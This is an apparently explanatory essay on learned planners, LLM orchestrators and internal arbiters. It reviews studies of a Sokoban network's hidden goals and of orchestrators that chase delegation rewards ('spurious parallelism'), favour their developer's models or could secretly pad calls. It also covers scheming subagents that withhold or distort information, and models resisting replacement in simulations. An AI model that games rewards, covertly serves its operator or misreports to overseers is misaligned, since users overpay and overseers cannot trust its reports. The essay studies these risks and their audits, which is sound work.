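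Good test results cannot rule out a self-interested manager. Demski and Garrabrant consider a program that should print only 1s. It might print a million of them and then a 0, and there is no general formula for how long an observer must watch programs of a given length before trusting them. Their main evidence that search can produce planners with goals other than the one it selects for came from evolution, which favoured humans for reproducing but left them wanting many other things.

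### Inside a network that plays Sokoban

Researchers have since studied planning in agents that play Sokoban, which are small enough to analyze in detail. In this puzzle, a player pushes boxes around a grid onto targets but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network called DRC that learned to play well without any built-in planner or model of the game.

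Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that they could predict the network's moves about 50 steps ahead from its internal activity. The network sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute. Training penalized each step by 0.1 and rewarded finishing a level with 10, so five steps of seemingly wasteful pacing increased its expected reward if they raised its chance of finishing by more than five percentage points.

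In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes, simple statistical models that extract one fact from a network's activity, to read the plans of a DRC agent. For every square, the probes estimated the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These estimates showed routes growing forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait before moving.

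To test whether the plans caused the moves, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then altered its internal activity to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as planned. The agent walked the longer route in 90 to 99 percent of levels, depending on which of the network's three layers they altered, and pushed a box along the longer route in 56 to 81 percent. Random changes of similar size produced the longer route about 30 percent of the time for walks and 4 to 32 percent for boxes, with wide variation. This is strong evidence that the plans guide the agent, but it does not show what the planner was trying to achieve, because the researchers chose the new route.

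Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further and worked out much of the planning procedure. The network they studied stores information in 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. They found that 59 of these hold planned routes. Erasing the information those channels carried over from the previous step lowered the share of levels the network solved by 58 percent, compared with 11 percent for the other 37 channels. The larger number of route channels doesn't fully explain this difference, because erasing only 37 of them, chosen at random, still lowered the share by 41 percent.

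The network extends each route one square at a time. Walls produce negative values that travel back along a blocked route and erase it. Where two routes would push a box in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active. This competition is the closest thing in the network to an arbiter, although nothing suggests that the routes have goals of their own. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main structures in four other networks they trained from different random starting points.

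The researchers also claim to have shown that a planner's goal can differ from the one it was trained on. The training reward favours short routes because each step reduces it by 0.1, but the strength of a planned route does not reflect its length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects the box to the target first. The researchers tested this on a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares, starting the network with both plans almost complete. When each plan needed two more squares, the network took the longer route, losing at least 0.6 in reward to the extra steps. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one two, it took the shorter.

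This fits the prediction that a learned planner will pursue something easier than the training objective. But calling it a different goal is debatable, because the network may be using a shortcut that approximates the trained goal. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the difference as benign, and think the part of the network that estimates future reward probably does take length into account. They cannot yet explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why a small change to an irrelevant obstacle sometimes changes its plan. The mismatch would be hard to notice in ordinary play, because the network has to build both routes from the beginning and the shorter one usually connects first.

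## Orchestrators of language-model agents

An orchestrator is a language model that manages other agents by writing to them in ordinary words. It splits a task, assigns the pieces and combines the results. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reviews the public accounts of three such systems. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code run several coding agents in parallel, and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can direct up to 100 subagents. An orchestrator often serves both the user who sets the task and the operator, the company that runs the system and charges for it.

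### What an orchestrator decides and knows

Suppose a buyer asks for a comparison of twenty suppliers. The orchestrator first decides how to divide the work, perhaps by supplier or by topic, such as price and reliability. It then starts the subagents. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, describe each new subagent by four choices:

$$\phi_i=(r_i,\,m_i,\,\tau_i,\,c_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the subagent's role, $m_i$ is the language model that runs it, $\tau_i$ is the set of tools it may use, and $c_i$ is its context (the instructions and background text it receives). A budget limits steps, agents, time or money. The orchestrator reads reports as they come back, leaves some out, merges the rest, and decides whether to start more subagents or stop.

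An orchestrator allocates a limited budget among subagents when it chooses their models, tools and context, how many to run, and when to stop. When it merges their reports, it allocates influence over the answer. A report it leaves out uses as much of the budget as any other but has no effect on the answer.

If each of the twenty subagents reads 100,000 words and returns a 1,000-word report, the orchestrator sees 1 percent as much text as they did, so the subagents have private information about the suppliers. But only the orchestrator sees all twenty reports and the options it did not choose, such as a cheaper model or another round of checks. The buyer gets a page or two and learns about the rest only if the operator shares its records. According to *Partial Routing* (2026), a lead agent that starts subagents without guidance delegates on its own judgement, with no measured outcomes and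 little user control.

### Kimi K2.5 and the reward for delegating

An orchestrator may pursue something other than the user's benefit because its training reward measured the wrong thing, because its operator has a commercial interest, or because training gave it a goal that nobody chose. The evidence is clearest for badly chosen rewards.

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), explains how the company used reinforcement learning to teach a model to delegate. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and used fixed copies of earlier versions of the model as subagents. It did not train both at once because a wrong answer does not show whether the orchestrator's plan or the subagents' execution was at fault.

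Moonshot had to prevent two opposite failures. In "serial collapse", the orchestrator does all the work itself and never learns to delegate. In "spurious parallelism", it starts many subagents without dividing the task in any useful way, because the reward pays for starting them. The reward had three parts:

$$r=\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}$$

The orchestrator earns $r_{\text{parallel}}$ for starting subagents, $r_{\text{finish}}$ when they complete their subtasks, and $r_{\text{perf}}$ for the quality of the final answer.

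Suppose an untrained orchestrator solves 60 percent of tasks alone and 50 percent when it delegates, but with practice could solve 80 percent by delegating. If it were rewarded only for solving tasks, it would learn to stop delegating before it improved. A bonus of 0.2 for delegating raises the average reward for doing so from 0.5 to 0.7, above the 0.6 for working alone, so it keeps practising. But if the bonus stayed, the orchestrator would also delegate a simple task that it could solve 95 percent of the time alone and only 85 percent of the time with help, because delegating would earn 1.05 on average, compared with 0.95 for working alone.

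The reward for completed subtasks discourages empty delegation, but an orchestrator could still earn it by assigning trivial subtasks. Moonshot therefore gradually reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training, which left only the reward for the answer.

Moonshot also limited the orchestrator's critical steps, a measure of how long a task takes when subagents work at the same time:

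$$\text{CriticalSteps}=\sum_{t}\Big(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}+\max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Big)$$

At each stage $t$, the formula adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of its slowest subagent. If three subagents take 20 steps each to do a job that one agent would do in 60, the total is 21, counting the orchestrator's one step. This rewards a division of labour that saves time. But ten subagents that take 20 steps each also count as 21, even if seven of them repeat the others' work. Moonshot points out that such extra subagents bring little benefit under this measure. However, they don't raise the total either, while a user who pays for computing would pay for all 200 subagent steps.

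Moonshot reports that, on searches requiring many separate facts, delegation raised a combined score for accuracy and completeness from 72.8 to 79.0 percent and made the system up to 4.5 times faster. According to Zhang's survey, the company has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the training. The case is therefore better evidence that a poorly chosen reward can produce delegation for show than that phasing out the reward stops it.

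Similar problems recur in the studies that Zhang reviews. When a whole team shares one reward, a subagent can contribute almost nothing and still collect it. Agents write longer messages when a judge scores them, and make unnecessary tool calls when successful calls earn a reward. A judge from the same model family as the agents can drift with them during training until its scores no longer reflect quality well. As of May 2026, Zhang had found no published method for training an orchestrator to decide when to stop.

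### Routing work to the operator's own models

An operator that sells access to its own models may earn more if its orchestrator uses them. *DecisionBench* (2026) measured how often orchestrators delegated to other models from their own developer. The rate expected by chance depended on how many of the eleven models in the pool came from that developer. If two of the ten other models did, for example, an orchestrator choosing at random would pick one of them 20 percent of the time.

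GPT-5.5 chose models from its own company 3.65 times as often as chance would predict, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so 1.85 times as often, but these figures come from only 52 and 27 delegations, respectively. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-3-Flash, with 594 delegations each, chose their own company's models about one and a half times as often as chance would predict. Anthropic's models showed no such preference, and Gemini-3.1-Pro chose Google's other models only 0.70 times as often as chance would predict.

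Su, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ToolOrchestra*, found a stronger tendency when they asked existing models to orchestrate. On 300 problems, GPT-5 chose GPT-5 or the smaller GPT-5-mini in 98 percent of cases. Qwen3-8B, a small model from a different company, relied heavily on GPT-5, so it seemed to default to the strongest tool whatever the cost.

These results show a bias in allocation, but they are weak evidence of a commercial motive. A model might select related models more often because its training data described them more fully, or because they were the best ones for the task. A comparison with chance does not account for the second possibility. Google's two models also leaned in opposite directions, which would be strange if company policy caused the bias. Su and colleagues chose the prompts and available tools for their test, and OpenAI had no part in running the system. Stronger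 evidence would come from a commercial service's records, including the price and quality of the models it passed over.

Operators can favour their own models. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, observe that a platform that supplies the models can limit its customers to a single family. They used data on bargaining between language models to study two people who each choose one of 13 models to negotiate for them. Limiting both people to Gemini models raised their combined payoff by about 11 percent, but only when the platform also removed an older Gemini model. If that model stayed available, both people might choose it and do worse than if they could choose from all 13.

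Limiting choice to one family can therefore help or harm customers, and the company that sells that family has a reason to do it either way. Madmon and Tennenholtz use the restriction to raise welfare, but their framework also allows for a mediator with a different objective.

An operator could also build its interest into training. Su and colleagues trained an orchestrator with a reward of

$$R=\begin{cases}M\cdot P & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

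where $M$ records how often the orchestrator used each tool, along with its accuracy, cost and speed, and $P$ gives the user's weight for each of these. Someone who cares about privacy, for instance, can give a high weight to searching local files instead of the internet. If an operator secretly added a high weight for its own model, the orchestrator would learn to call that model more often whenever it could still get the answer right. Users would see correct answers and have little reason to suspect that they were paying too much for them.

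### Preferences that nobody chose

Training can also leave a model with preferences that neither the user nor the operator wanted. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that select and summarize information, much as an orchestrator does when it merges reports. Several of the twelve models, which came from six providers, consistently favoured particular sources. These preferences could outweigh the content itself, and they persisted when the researchers told the models to avoid them.

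Models may also favour reports from models in their own family. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four models judged how well other models handled customers' complaints. Each judge favoured its own family most, although the effect was much smaller for GPT-5. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), however, researchers switched the names on plans for defending computer networks. Across 108 comparisons, a judge's scores did not change on average when another model's plan carried the judge's own name. Both results could be right if judges respond to a familiar writing style and ignore the name attached to it.

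A model's judgement may favour its developer even when the model is not comparing reports. *Value Leakage* (2026) showed models a post that mentioned an AI company and asked how likely language models were to lead to human-level AI by 2035. The models tended to give a higher probability when the post named their own developer, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9 percent lower.

All of these are biases in judgement, which is weaker than having a goal. Suppose an orchestrator prefers reports from one model. If this is only a bias, it will affect the result when the orchestrator compares reports, but its effect will disappear if someone else compares them. An orchestrator with the goal of promoting that model would then look for another way to promote it, perhaps by giving rival models too little context to write a good report. These studies provide no evidence of an orchestrator that does this.

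### Scheming as agency loss

In the January 2026 position paper *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar argue that economists already have the tools to analyse such conflicts. They treat a supervisor as the principal and the subagents it delegates to as its agents. Subagents have private information because they read different material, a supervisor can take in only a limited amount of text, and nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computations. A subagent that also has its own goal may report selectively.

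In economics, agency loss is the gap between what the principal intended and what the system does. Rauba and colleagues define scheming as deliberately withholding, distorting or shaping information to advance a goal that conflicts with the principal's. They argue that scheming is a rational response to imperfect monitoring when a subagent has such a goal, has private information and knows about the oversight. The problem is moral hazard if the subagent hides what it is doing now, and adverse selection if it hides what kind of agent it is in order to gain trust it can use later, as when a seller conceals a car's faults.

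In their example, a gold miner's employer cannot see how hard he works. A good result is worth \$2,000 to the employer and a bad one \$500, and hard work raises the chance of a good result from one-third to two-thirds. With a fixed wage, the miner does not work hard, so the employer pays him nothing and expects a profit of \$1,000. A \$100 bonus for a good result makes him work hard and raises the employer's expected profit to about \$1,433.

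One objection that Rauba and colleagues answer is that real agents may not maximize anything consistently. They reply that language models fit the economic assumption better than people do, because developers explicitly train them to optimize an objective. But a trained model need not pursue the objective its developers used, as work on learned planners shows, and it may not pursue any single objective.

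Another objection is that better technology could let the supervisor see everything. A convincing reply is that delegation would have little point if checking the work took no effort. In the supplier example, an orchestrator that read all two million words would repeat its subagents' work.

Critics may also doubt that economic remedies would work on AI agents. Rauba and colleagues answer that a designer can either limit the possible outcomes or change the agents' incentives. But Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents whose decisions nobody can interpret and that act at unprecedented speed and scale.

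The miner's bonus works because he wants money. A subagent that has finished learning, like those in Moonshot's training, gains nothing from a reward after the task. Its designers can change its incentives by training it again or perhaps by altering its instructions. Limiting its tools or budget is simpler, because those limits work whatever its incentives are.

Rauba and colleagues report no experiment of their own, and the evidence they cite for conflicting goals comes largely from simulations in which a model faced replacement or some other conflict. They also attribute those goals mainly to the subagents and treat the supervisor as the one who suffers the loss. If the orchestrator is self-interested, the user is the principal who suffers the loss, and the most important private information is the orchestrator's knowledge of how it allocated the work.

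### Who can walk away

Rauba and colleagues assume that the miner has no other job and cannot choose unemployment, so the employer can offer a wage of zero. A subagent that an orchestrator starts for a single task is in a similar position, because it has no other task to take up and stops running once it reports. Its outside option is worth nothing, so any terms satisfy its participation constraint. Unlike the constrained mediator in reinforcement learning, an orchestrator does not need its subagents' consent.

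Incentive compatibility can still matter, because even a subagent that cannot leave can misreport what it found. Some subagents also have an outside option, because they belong to another company that can refuse the work or raise its price. Zhang's survey mentions that Moonshot has previewed a way for agents from different companies to work together.

Myerson's seller leaves a good unsold to reduce the gains that high-value buyers keep. Subagents that receive no payment and cannot refuse have no such gains for an orchestrator to reduce. The theory therefore applies one level up, to the operator's dealings with people who can refuse. These are mainly users, who could use a single model or do the work themselves, and developers, who could build on another platform or sell their models elsewhere.

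Suppose a user values a report at \$10 and could get \$5 of net benefit from using a single model instead. An operator's orchestrator needs only \$2 of calls to its models to write the report, and the operator keeps 20 percent of what it charges for calls.

| Operator's policy | User pays | Computing cost | Operator keeps | User's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the necessary calls | \$2.00 | \$1.60 | \$0.40 | \$8.00 |
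| Unnecessary calls added | \$5.00 | \$4.00 | \$1.00 | \$5.00 |
| Necessary calls and a \$3 fee | \$5.00 | \$1.60 | \$3.40 | \$5.00 |

If the operator can earn money only from calls, it gains 60 cents by adding unnecessary ones, and the user loses \$3. The other \$2.40 pays for wasted computing. A fee would let the operator take more from the user without any waste, much as a fully informed broker does. But an operator that doesn't know how much each user values the report might set the fee too high for some users, as Myerson's seller does.

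The user's option of using a single model instead limits the loss from unnecessary calls. A user who pays \$5 is no worse off than with a single model, and so has no reason to complain. But the user cannot tell from the bill whether money went on unnecessary calls, because the user does not know how many calls the task required. A bidder who cannot tell whether an auctioneer has invented a rival bid faces a similar problem.

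A developer whose model the orchestrator passes over would see lower sales but not know why. Each subagent has access only to its own part of the work. The operator holds the full records, so it is in the best position to notice the waste, but it also profits from the extra calls.

### Incompetence that resembles self-interest

A wasteful orchestrator may simply be bad at its job. Gao and colleagues tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems of eight types, including searching the web, downloading files and finding the cause of a computer failure. All ten could choose from the same six subagent models. The orchestrators could not use tools, answer the questions themselves or see the whole of any task.

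GPT-5.4 was the best orchestrator, with an average score of 50.5. Qwen3-30b, the weakest, averaged 25.2, barely more than the 24.4 that the best subagent model scored alone. On the downloading task, Qwen3-30b's team scored 21.7, although every model in the pool scored at least 33.5 alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 also did worse on this task as an orchestrator (34.3) than alone (40.1), but on average it did better as an orchestrator. The restrictions on orchestrators may explain part of these losses.

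A language model also scored how well the orchestrators split tasks, delegated them and merged the results. Merging was consistently the weakest stage. Running more subagents at once did not reliably save more time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most at once on average, but it saved less time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Kimi may run so many as a lasting effect of the early reward for delegating, but the large Qwen3.5 model also ran many more than most, so the comparison does not establish this.

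Nobody in this experiment had a commercial reason to waste calls, yet Qwen3-30b often cost more than the larger Qwen model and achieved less. High spending and idle or redundant subagents are therefore poor evidence of self-interest unless they also benefit the operator.

### Training, records and audits

Some remedies improve the orchestrator's judgement. Gao and colleagues extracted lessons and descriptions of each model's abilities from past attempts and gave them to the orchestrator, which improved its results on several tasks. *Partial Routing* uses a similar method to choose between models, and reports that collecting the data cost about \$30 for one set of coding tasks.

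Training can also correct an existing bias. Su and colleagues changed the prices and the available tools from one training problem to the next, so that their orchestrator could not rely on a favourite. The resulting small model scored 37.1 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, compared with 35.1 percent for GPT-5, and was 2.5 times as efficient. On another test, it called GPT-5 in only about 40 percent of its steps. This is good evidence that orchestration can avoid favouritism, but such training does not protect users from an operator that wants it.

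That would require someone outside the company to see how the orchestrator allocates work. Zhang proposes a standard record of every decision to start a subagent, delegate, send a message, use a tool, merge results or stop. *Scientist World* (2026), which builds research environments for AI agents, already has a coordinator that keeps a similar record, listing the assigned agent, budget, results and next role at every step. Kolt argues more generally that AI agents need new technical and legal infrastructure to make their activities visible and settle who is liable for harm. Rauba and colleagues list audits triggered by unusual behaviour among the open research questions.

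Records show which model the orchestrator chose, but not how well the alternatives would have done. An independent auditor could find out by repeating a random sample of tasks with other models. Suppose the orchestrator gave 100 sampled tasks to the operator's own model at \$5 each, and a rival's model does 80 of them equally well for \$2 each. Users would have overpaid by \$240. To find out whether poor judgement was to blame, the auditor could also look for tasks that went to a rival when the operator's model would have done them better or more cheaply. An orchestrator that merely chose badly should sometimes have made that mistake too.

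## The regress objection to an internal arbiter

An auditor can question the company that runs an orchestrator, and anyone can find a firm's headquarters. The arbiter inside a single mind is different, because theorists posit it to explain how the mind chooses. A long-standing objection holds that such an arbiter explains nothing, because it has to choose too. Philosophers call an inner agent of this kind a homunculus, Latin for "little man". Applied to an arbiter, the objection has five steps:

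1. A person chooses sensibly among options, and this needs an explanation.
2. The explanation is that an arbiter inside the person chooses among the claims of the person's components.
3. An arbiter's choices are sensible in the same way as the person's.
4. Anything that chooses sensibly does so because an arbiter inside it chooses.
5. The arbiter therefore contains a second arbiter, which contains a third, and so on without end.

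A mind has only finitely many parts, so at least one of the first four steps must be false.

The objection adapts an argument in Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against what he called the intellectualist legend. According to this legend, people act intelligently only if they first consider a suitable rule and then apply it, as if a chef had to recite a recipe to himself before cooking. But people can consider rules well or badly, so considering a rule intelligently would require earlier reflection too. A hero about to save a drowning man would have to think of a relevant maxim, rather than a recipe or a rule of logic. To do that intelligently, he would first have to reflect on how to reflect, and he could never start the rescue. Ryle argued similarly about acts of will. If pulling a trigger is voluntary only because an act of will came first, that act needs an earlier one to be voluntary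 itself.

Ryle in effect rejects step 4. A clown who trips on purpose does one thing skilfully, not two, and a wit can make good jokes without knowing any rules for making them. A simple chess program also counts against step 4, because it looks several moves ahead, scores the resulting positions with a fixed formula and picks the move that scores best, with no arbiter choosing among its parts. Rejecting step 4 stops the regress but weakens the case for an arbiter, since an agent can evidently choose without one.

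### Simpler and simpler agents

The standard reply rejects step 3. Around 1960, the psychologist Fred Attneave argued that the regress is endless only if the homunculus has to do everything the person does. If other parts of the brain have already done some of the work, the homunculus can be simpler than the person. Jerry Fodor gave an example in 1968, in which a little man in the head ties a person's shoes by following a book of instructions. If a step is complicated, he looks up instructions for that step too. The process ends with elementary steps that the nervous system can perform without instructions.

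Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, quotes his 1978 account. A programmer who wants a computer to understand English questions divides the work among subsystems that evaluate, remember and oversee. Each of these is a team of less clever subsystems, and the division continues until a part only has to pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do. He recalls in Big Think's *When Daniel Dennett Changes His Mind* that his first book dismissed such committees as making matters worse. William Lycan added in the 1980s that agents need not give way to machinery at any single level. A part that looks like a mechanism from the level above may look like an agent with its own subsystems from the level below.

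This reply works for Myerson's revenue-maximizing seller. Suppose again that A's value is uniform on [0,1] and B's on [0,2], and that they report 0.8 and 1.2. One part of the seller doubles each report. A second subtracts 1 from A's doubled report and 2 from B's, which leaves 0.6 and 0.4. A third picks the larger result, and a fourth releases the good if that result is above zero. None of these parts has revenue as its goal, but together they choose the allocation that maximizes it.

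Ngo faces a similar objection because he describes agents as coalitions of subagents. A critic pointed out that if every agent is such a coalition, the division can never end. Ngo answered that it ends with subagents whose jobs are very simple. One that picks up a cup might plan only a second ahead, with a payoff of 1 for success, 0 for failure and −10 for knocking the cup over.

*Reductionism ad absurdum* disputes the standard reply. It cites earlier work by Nizami, who held that Attneave's scheme was wrong and that Dennett's apparently derived from it. It also argues that neuroscientists who decode an animal's brain signals are themselves doing the work of the missing homunculus. This concern is fair, because a researcher may be able to read a plan from a brain that does not use it. To show that the brain uses the plan, the researcher has to change the plan and see whether the behaviour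 changes too, as Bush and colleagues did with the network that plays Sokoban.

### When a clever homunculus is acceptable

Sober (1982), in *Why Must Homunculi Be So Stupid?*, points out that an inner agent as capable as the whole can sometimes explain what the whole does. An animal may digest a meal because a parasite in its gut can digest that food. The parasite explains how this animal digested this meal, but not what digestion is. Similarly, if surgeons found clever little men in someone's head, the men would help explain how that person avoids walking into walls, but not what seeing is.

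The regress objection therefore applies only to theories that use a self-interested arbiter to explain how a mind or an artificial agent can choose at all. If a firm left its engineers idle in March because the chief executive set too high a price for them, her decision explains the idleness even though she is as complicated as anyone else, because the explanation is not meant to show what choosing is. The same is true of explanations that involve rulers and auctioneers.

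### What self-interest adds

A referee between the novel and the marathon could be a rule that alternates evenings, which only has to track which one is next. An arbiter with its own aims, however, seems to need preferences, beliefs about what the components would accept, and a plan for getting more from them. A theory of agency is supposed to explain these things, so step 3 becomes harder to reject.

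But much of this complexity comes from private information. A benevolent broker that cannot run a deficit also needs beliefs about how the traders' values are distributed, because the trades it should block depend on that distribution. If a profit-seeking broker knows both traders' values, it doesn't need these beliefs.

An arbiter's aim can also be a single quantity, such as revenue, and its policy can be a formula. Applying a reserve price of 1/2 takes no intelligence, but a price that never changes is a fixed rule. If the range of values widens from [0,1] to [0,2], an arbiter that aims for revenue should raise the reserve to 1. We still have to explain what would raise it.

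An arbiter could pursue revenue with a very simple procedure. Suppose it faces one component whose value for each offer is a new random draw from [0,1]. After every large batch of offers, the arbiter moves its price by 0.05, and it reverses direction whenever average revenue falls. If the price starts at 0.30 and rises, average revenue grows from 0.21 to 0.25 at a price of 0.50. At 0.55 it falls slightly, so the arbiter lowers the price again. If values later spread over [0,2], the same procedure raises the price to about 1. The arbiter only has to remember the last revenue figure and compare it with the new one. Dennett's division ends at tasks of this kind.

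However, a component that understands this procedure can exploit it. If the component refuses every price above 0.20, the price will settle near 0.20. To resist, the arbiter would have to recognize the tactic, which would require beliefs about the component's plans. Alternatively, the arbiter could commit to a price, which earned more in the earlier two-period example than reconsidering after a refusal. A self-interested arbiter may therefore do best by committing to a fixed rule, which takes less intelligence to follow.

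Dennett later separated self-interest from intelligence in a different way. In a computer, a "benevolent scheduler" distributes processing time, and no circuit risks starving. He came to believe that neurons, by contrast, compete for energy, raw materials and influence over the networks they belong to. A neuron would then have something like interests of its own, despite being no more intelligent than a yeast cell. Natural selection made bacteria good at competing because the winners left more descendants, but most neurons do not divide, so the proposal needs another explanation for what makes them competitive. It also attributes self-interest to the components, not to an arbiter.

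### An arbiter with one specialized ability

Even a complicated arbiter may be complicated in only one respect. To divide evenings between writing a novel and training for a marathon, it must judge which project is more urgent, but it doesn't need to know how to write or run.

Psychologists have proposed a specialist of this kind, called the central executive, which controls other mental processes by allocating memory and attention to them. Alan Allport complained in 1993 that its explanatory powers were practically unlimited. *The Central Executive System* answers that later research has made the idea testable. When someone adds 123,145 and 224,187 in their head, the executive keeps the numbers in memory, suppresses distractions and switches back to the sum after an interruption, but it does not do the adding.

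In 2000, Akira Miyake and colleagues gave people three tasks for each of these functions and found evidence that the functions were distinct. Naomi Friedman and Miyake later found that suppressing automatic responses was closely related to ignoring distractions, but that neither was related to resisting interference from information that used to be relevant. This contradicted an earlier claim that a single ability underlay all three. If that claim had relied on an executive that could explain any result, no finding could have contradicted it.

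Experiments on monkeys also provide physical evidence of control. When researchers cooled the prefrontal cortex, activity fell in a distant brain region and the monkeys became worse at recalling items from working memory.

Critics may say that maintaining, switching and suppressing are things the person does, so the executive is still a homunculus. *The Central Executive System* replies that many of these operations seem to happen inside the person without being the person's own acts, much like digestion. Even if they are the person's acts, they explain more than a general ability to add would. For instance, someone may make mistakes in addition while memorizing letters and hearing loud music because memorizing the letters uses resources that would otherwise suppress the noise.

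This evidence supports a coordinator with a narrow job, but not a self-interested one. The executive helps with whatever sum the person wants to do, and the experiments gave it no reason to prefer one sum to another.

### Planners and doers

In Shefrin and Thaler's model of self-control, the inner arbiter has an aim. Each period has its own doer, who cares only about pleasure in that period. The arbiter, called the planner, cares about all the periods. It can restrain a doer by making spending less enjoyable, for instance through guilt, or by limiting what the doer can spend, for instance by joining a pension plan.

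The planner consumes nothing, and its payoff depends only on the doers' payoffs, so it is a benevolent arbiter that represents the person's lifetime interests. Suppose someone has 120 to spend over three years. The first year's doer would spend all of it. If each extra unit of spending in a year brings less pleasure than the last, a planner that treats the years alike will allow 40 in each. A planner with its own interest, such as a love of saving for its own sake, might allow only 30 a year and leave 30 unspent.

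Underspending alone would not reveal such an interest, because a benevolent planner might hold back 30 in case the person lived longer than expected. A guaranteed income for life would help distinguish this planner from one that loved saving, because it would remove only the benevolent planner's reason for holding money back.

In Brocas and Carrillo's model, the far-sighted system (the planner) does not know how much the short-sighted one (the doer) wants something now. Suppose a treat is worth 10 to the doer on a hard day and 4 on an ordinary day, and leaves the person 6 worse off later. An hour of work leaves the doer 5 worse off now and the person 4 better off later. If the planner allows a treat only after an hour of work, the doer will take one only on hard days. On those days, the person gains a net 4 from the treat and loses a net 1 on the work. If half of all days are hard, the person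 gains an average of 1.5 a day under this rule, compared with 1 if treats were unrestricted.

This planner also weighs the present against the future on the person's behalf. It weighs them differently from the doer, but it does not profit at the expense of the person as a whole. Both models can explain why someone joins a savings plan or makes rules about treats. They take the person's long-term preferences as given, so by Sober's distinction they explain particular choices but not what choosing is.

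### Bargaining among successive selves

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explained self-control without a planner. His account starts from evidence that people and animals discount future rewards roughly according to

$$V=\frac{A}{1+kD}$$

where $A$ is the size of the reward, $D$ is the delay, and $k$ measures impatience. This formula makes preferences reverse as a temptation gets closer.

Suppose the novelist can stay up watching films on Friday night, which is worth 55, or go to bed early and write well on Saturday, which is worth 100. Let $k$ be 1, with delay measured in days. A week in advance, the films are worth about 6.9 to her and the writing about 11.1, so she plans to go to bed early. On Friday night the films are worth 55 and the writing only 50, so she stays up.

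If she could choose for three Fridays at once, she would go to bed early, because the films would be worth about 65.5 in total and the writing about 67.4. She can't bind her later selves, but she may see tonight's choice as a guide to what they will do. Suppose that if she stays up tonight, she will also stay up on the next two Fridays. Going to bed early is then better if it gives her at least about a 73 percent chance of doing the same on both later Fridays.

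Ainslie compared this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma among successive selves. Each self is tempted to give in, but holds back because a lapse would make later selves expect more lapses and so have less reason to hold out. The resulting equilibrium among the selves looks like a rule imposed by a planner. The regress does not start, because each self only compares two values and needs no arbiter inside it.

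The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that a person's choice tonight may be evidence of what she will do later without causing it. Staying up might reveal a weak will, but going to bed would not strengthen it. Ainslie can reply that people predict their own behaviour partly from what they have already done. If a lapse makes her doubt that she will keep the rule, it removes some of her reason for keeping it and helps to cause the next lapse.

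In a 2003 experiment, Ainslie and John Monterosso found that rats were more willing to wait for a larger reward when one choice determined a series of rewards. This suggests that grouping choices can increase patience without a sophisticated planner. But the experimenters grouped the rewards for the rats, so the experiment does not show how the novelist would group her Fridays herself.

### Who guards the guards?

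Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, discusses a similar regress in the enforcement of rules. The Roman poet Juvenal suggested it was useless to put wives under guard, because no one could trust the guards. If every guard needs another guard, enforcement requires an endless supply of them. Because this regress is about honesty, replacing each guard with a less intelligent one solves it only if the last one is too simple to have interests. Hurwicz gives the example of a device that nobody can bribe, which slashes the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit.

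Hurwicz also criticizes the idea that a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, enforces itself. Players may have illegal strategies that the rules leave out, and someone still has to carry out the prescribed outcome. For example, an auction that makes honest bidding optimal does not stop the winner from refusing to pay.

He describes several ways to stop the regress among human guards. Some officials, whom he calls intervenors, have the power to stop corruption and ethical standards that keep them from taking part in it. Voters can remove supervisors who tolerate corrupt subordinates. Ambition can also help. In one example, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until higher officials caught them in a sting that advanced those officials' careers. Alchian and Demsetz's monitor also stays honest out of self-interest, because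 she keeps what the team saves.

Guards can also watch one another in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Hurwicz says this works if being watched is enough to make a guard honest. Whether it is enough depends on how much it costs to buy a guard's silence. Suppose guard 1 can steal 10, and any guard who reports another earns 4. Guard 1 could pay guard 2 just over 4 to ignore the theft, pay guard 3 the same to ignore the bribe, and keep nearly 2. No third bribe is needed, because only guard 1 watches guard 3. If the reward were 6, the two bribes would cost more than 12 and guard 1 would lose money. Adding a fourth guard while keeping the reward at 4 would also raise the total cost of the bribes above 12. In either case, someone outside the circle must pay the rewards.

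*Fundamental theory of institutions* (Myerson, 2009) suggests an alternative theory of enforcement based on curb sets. A curb set is a group of strategies such that anyone who expects the others to stay within it does best by staying within it too. Driving on the right and driving on the left are both examples. Drivers in a country follow the one they expect others to follow, and no final guardian has to enforce it.

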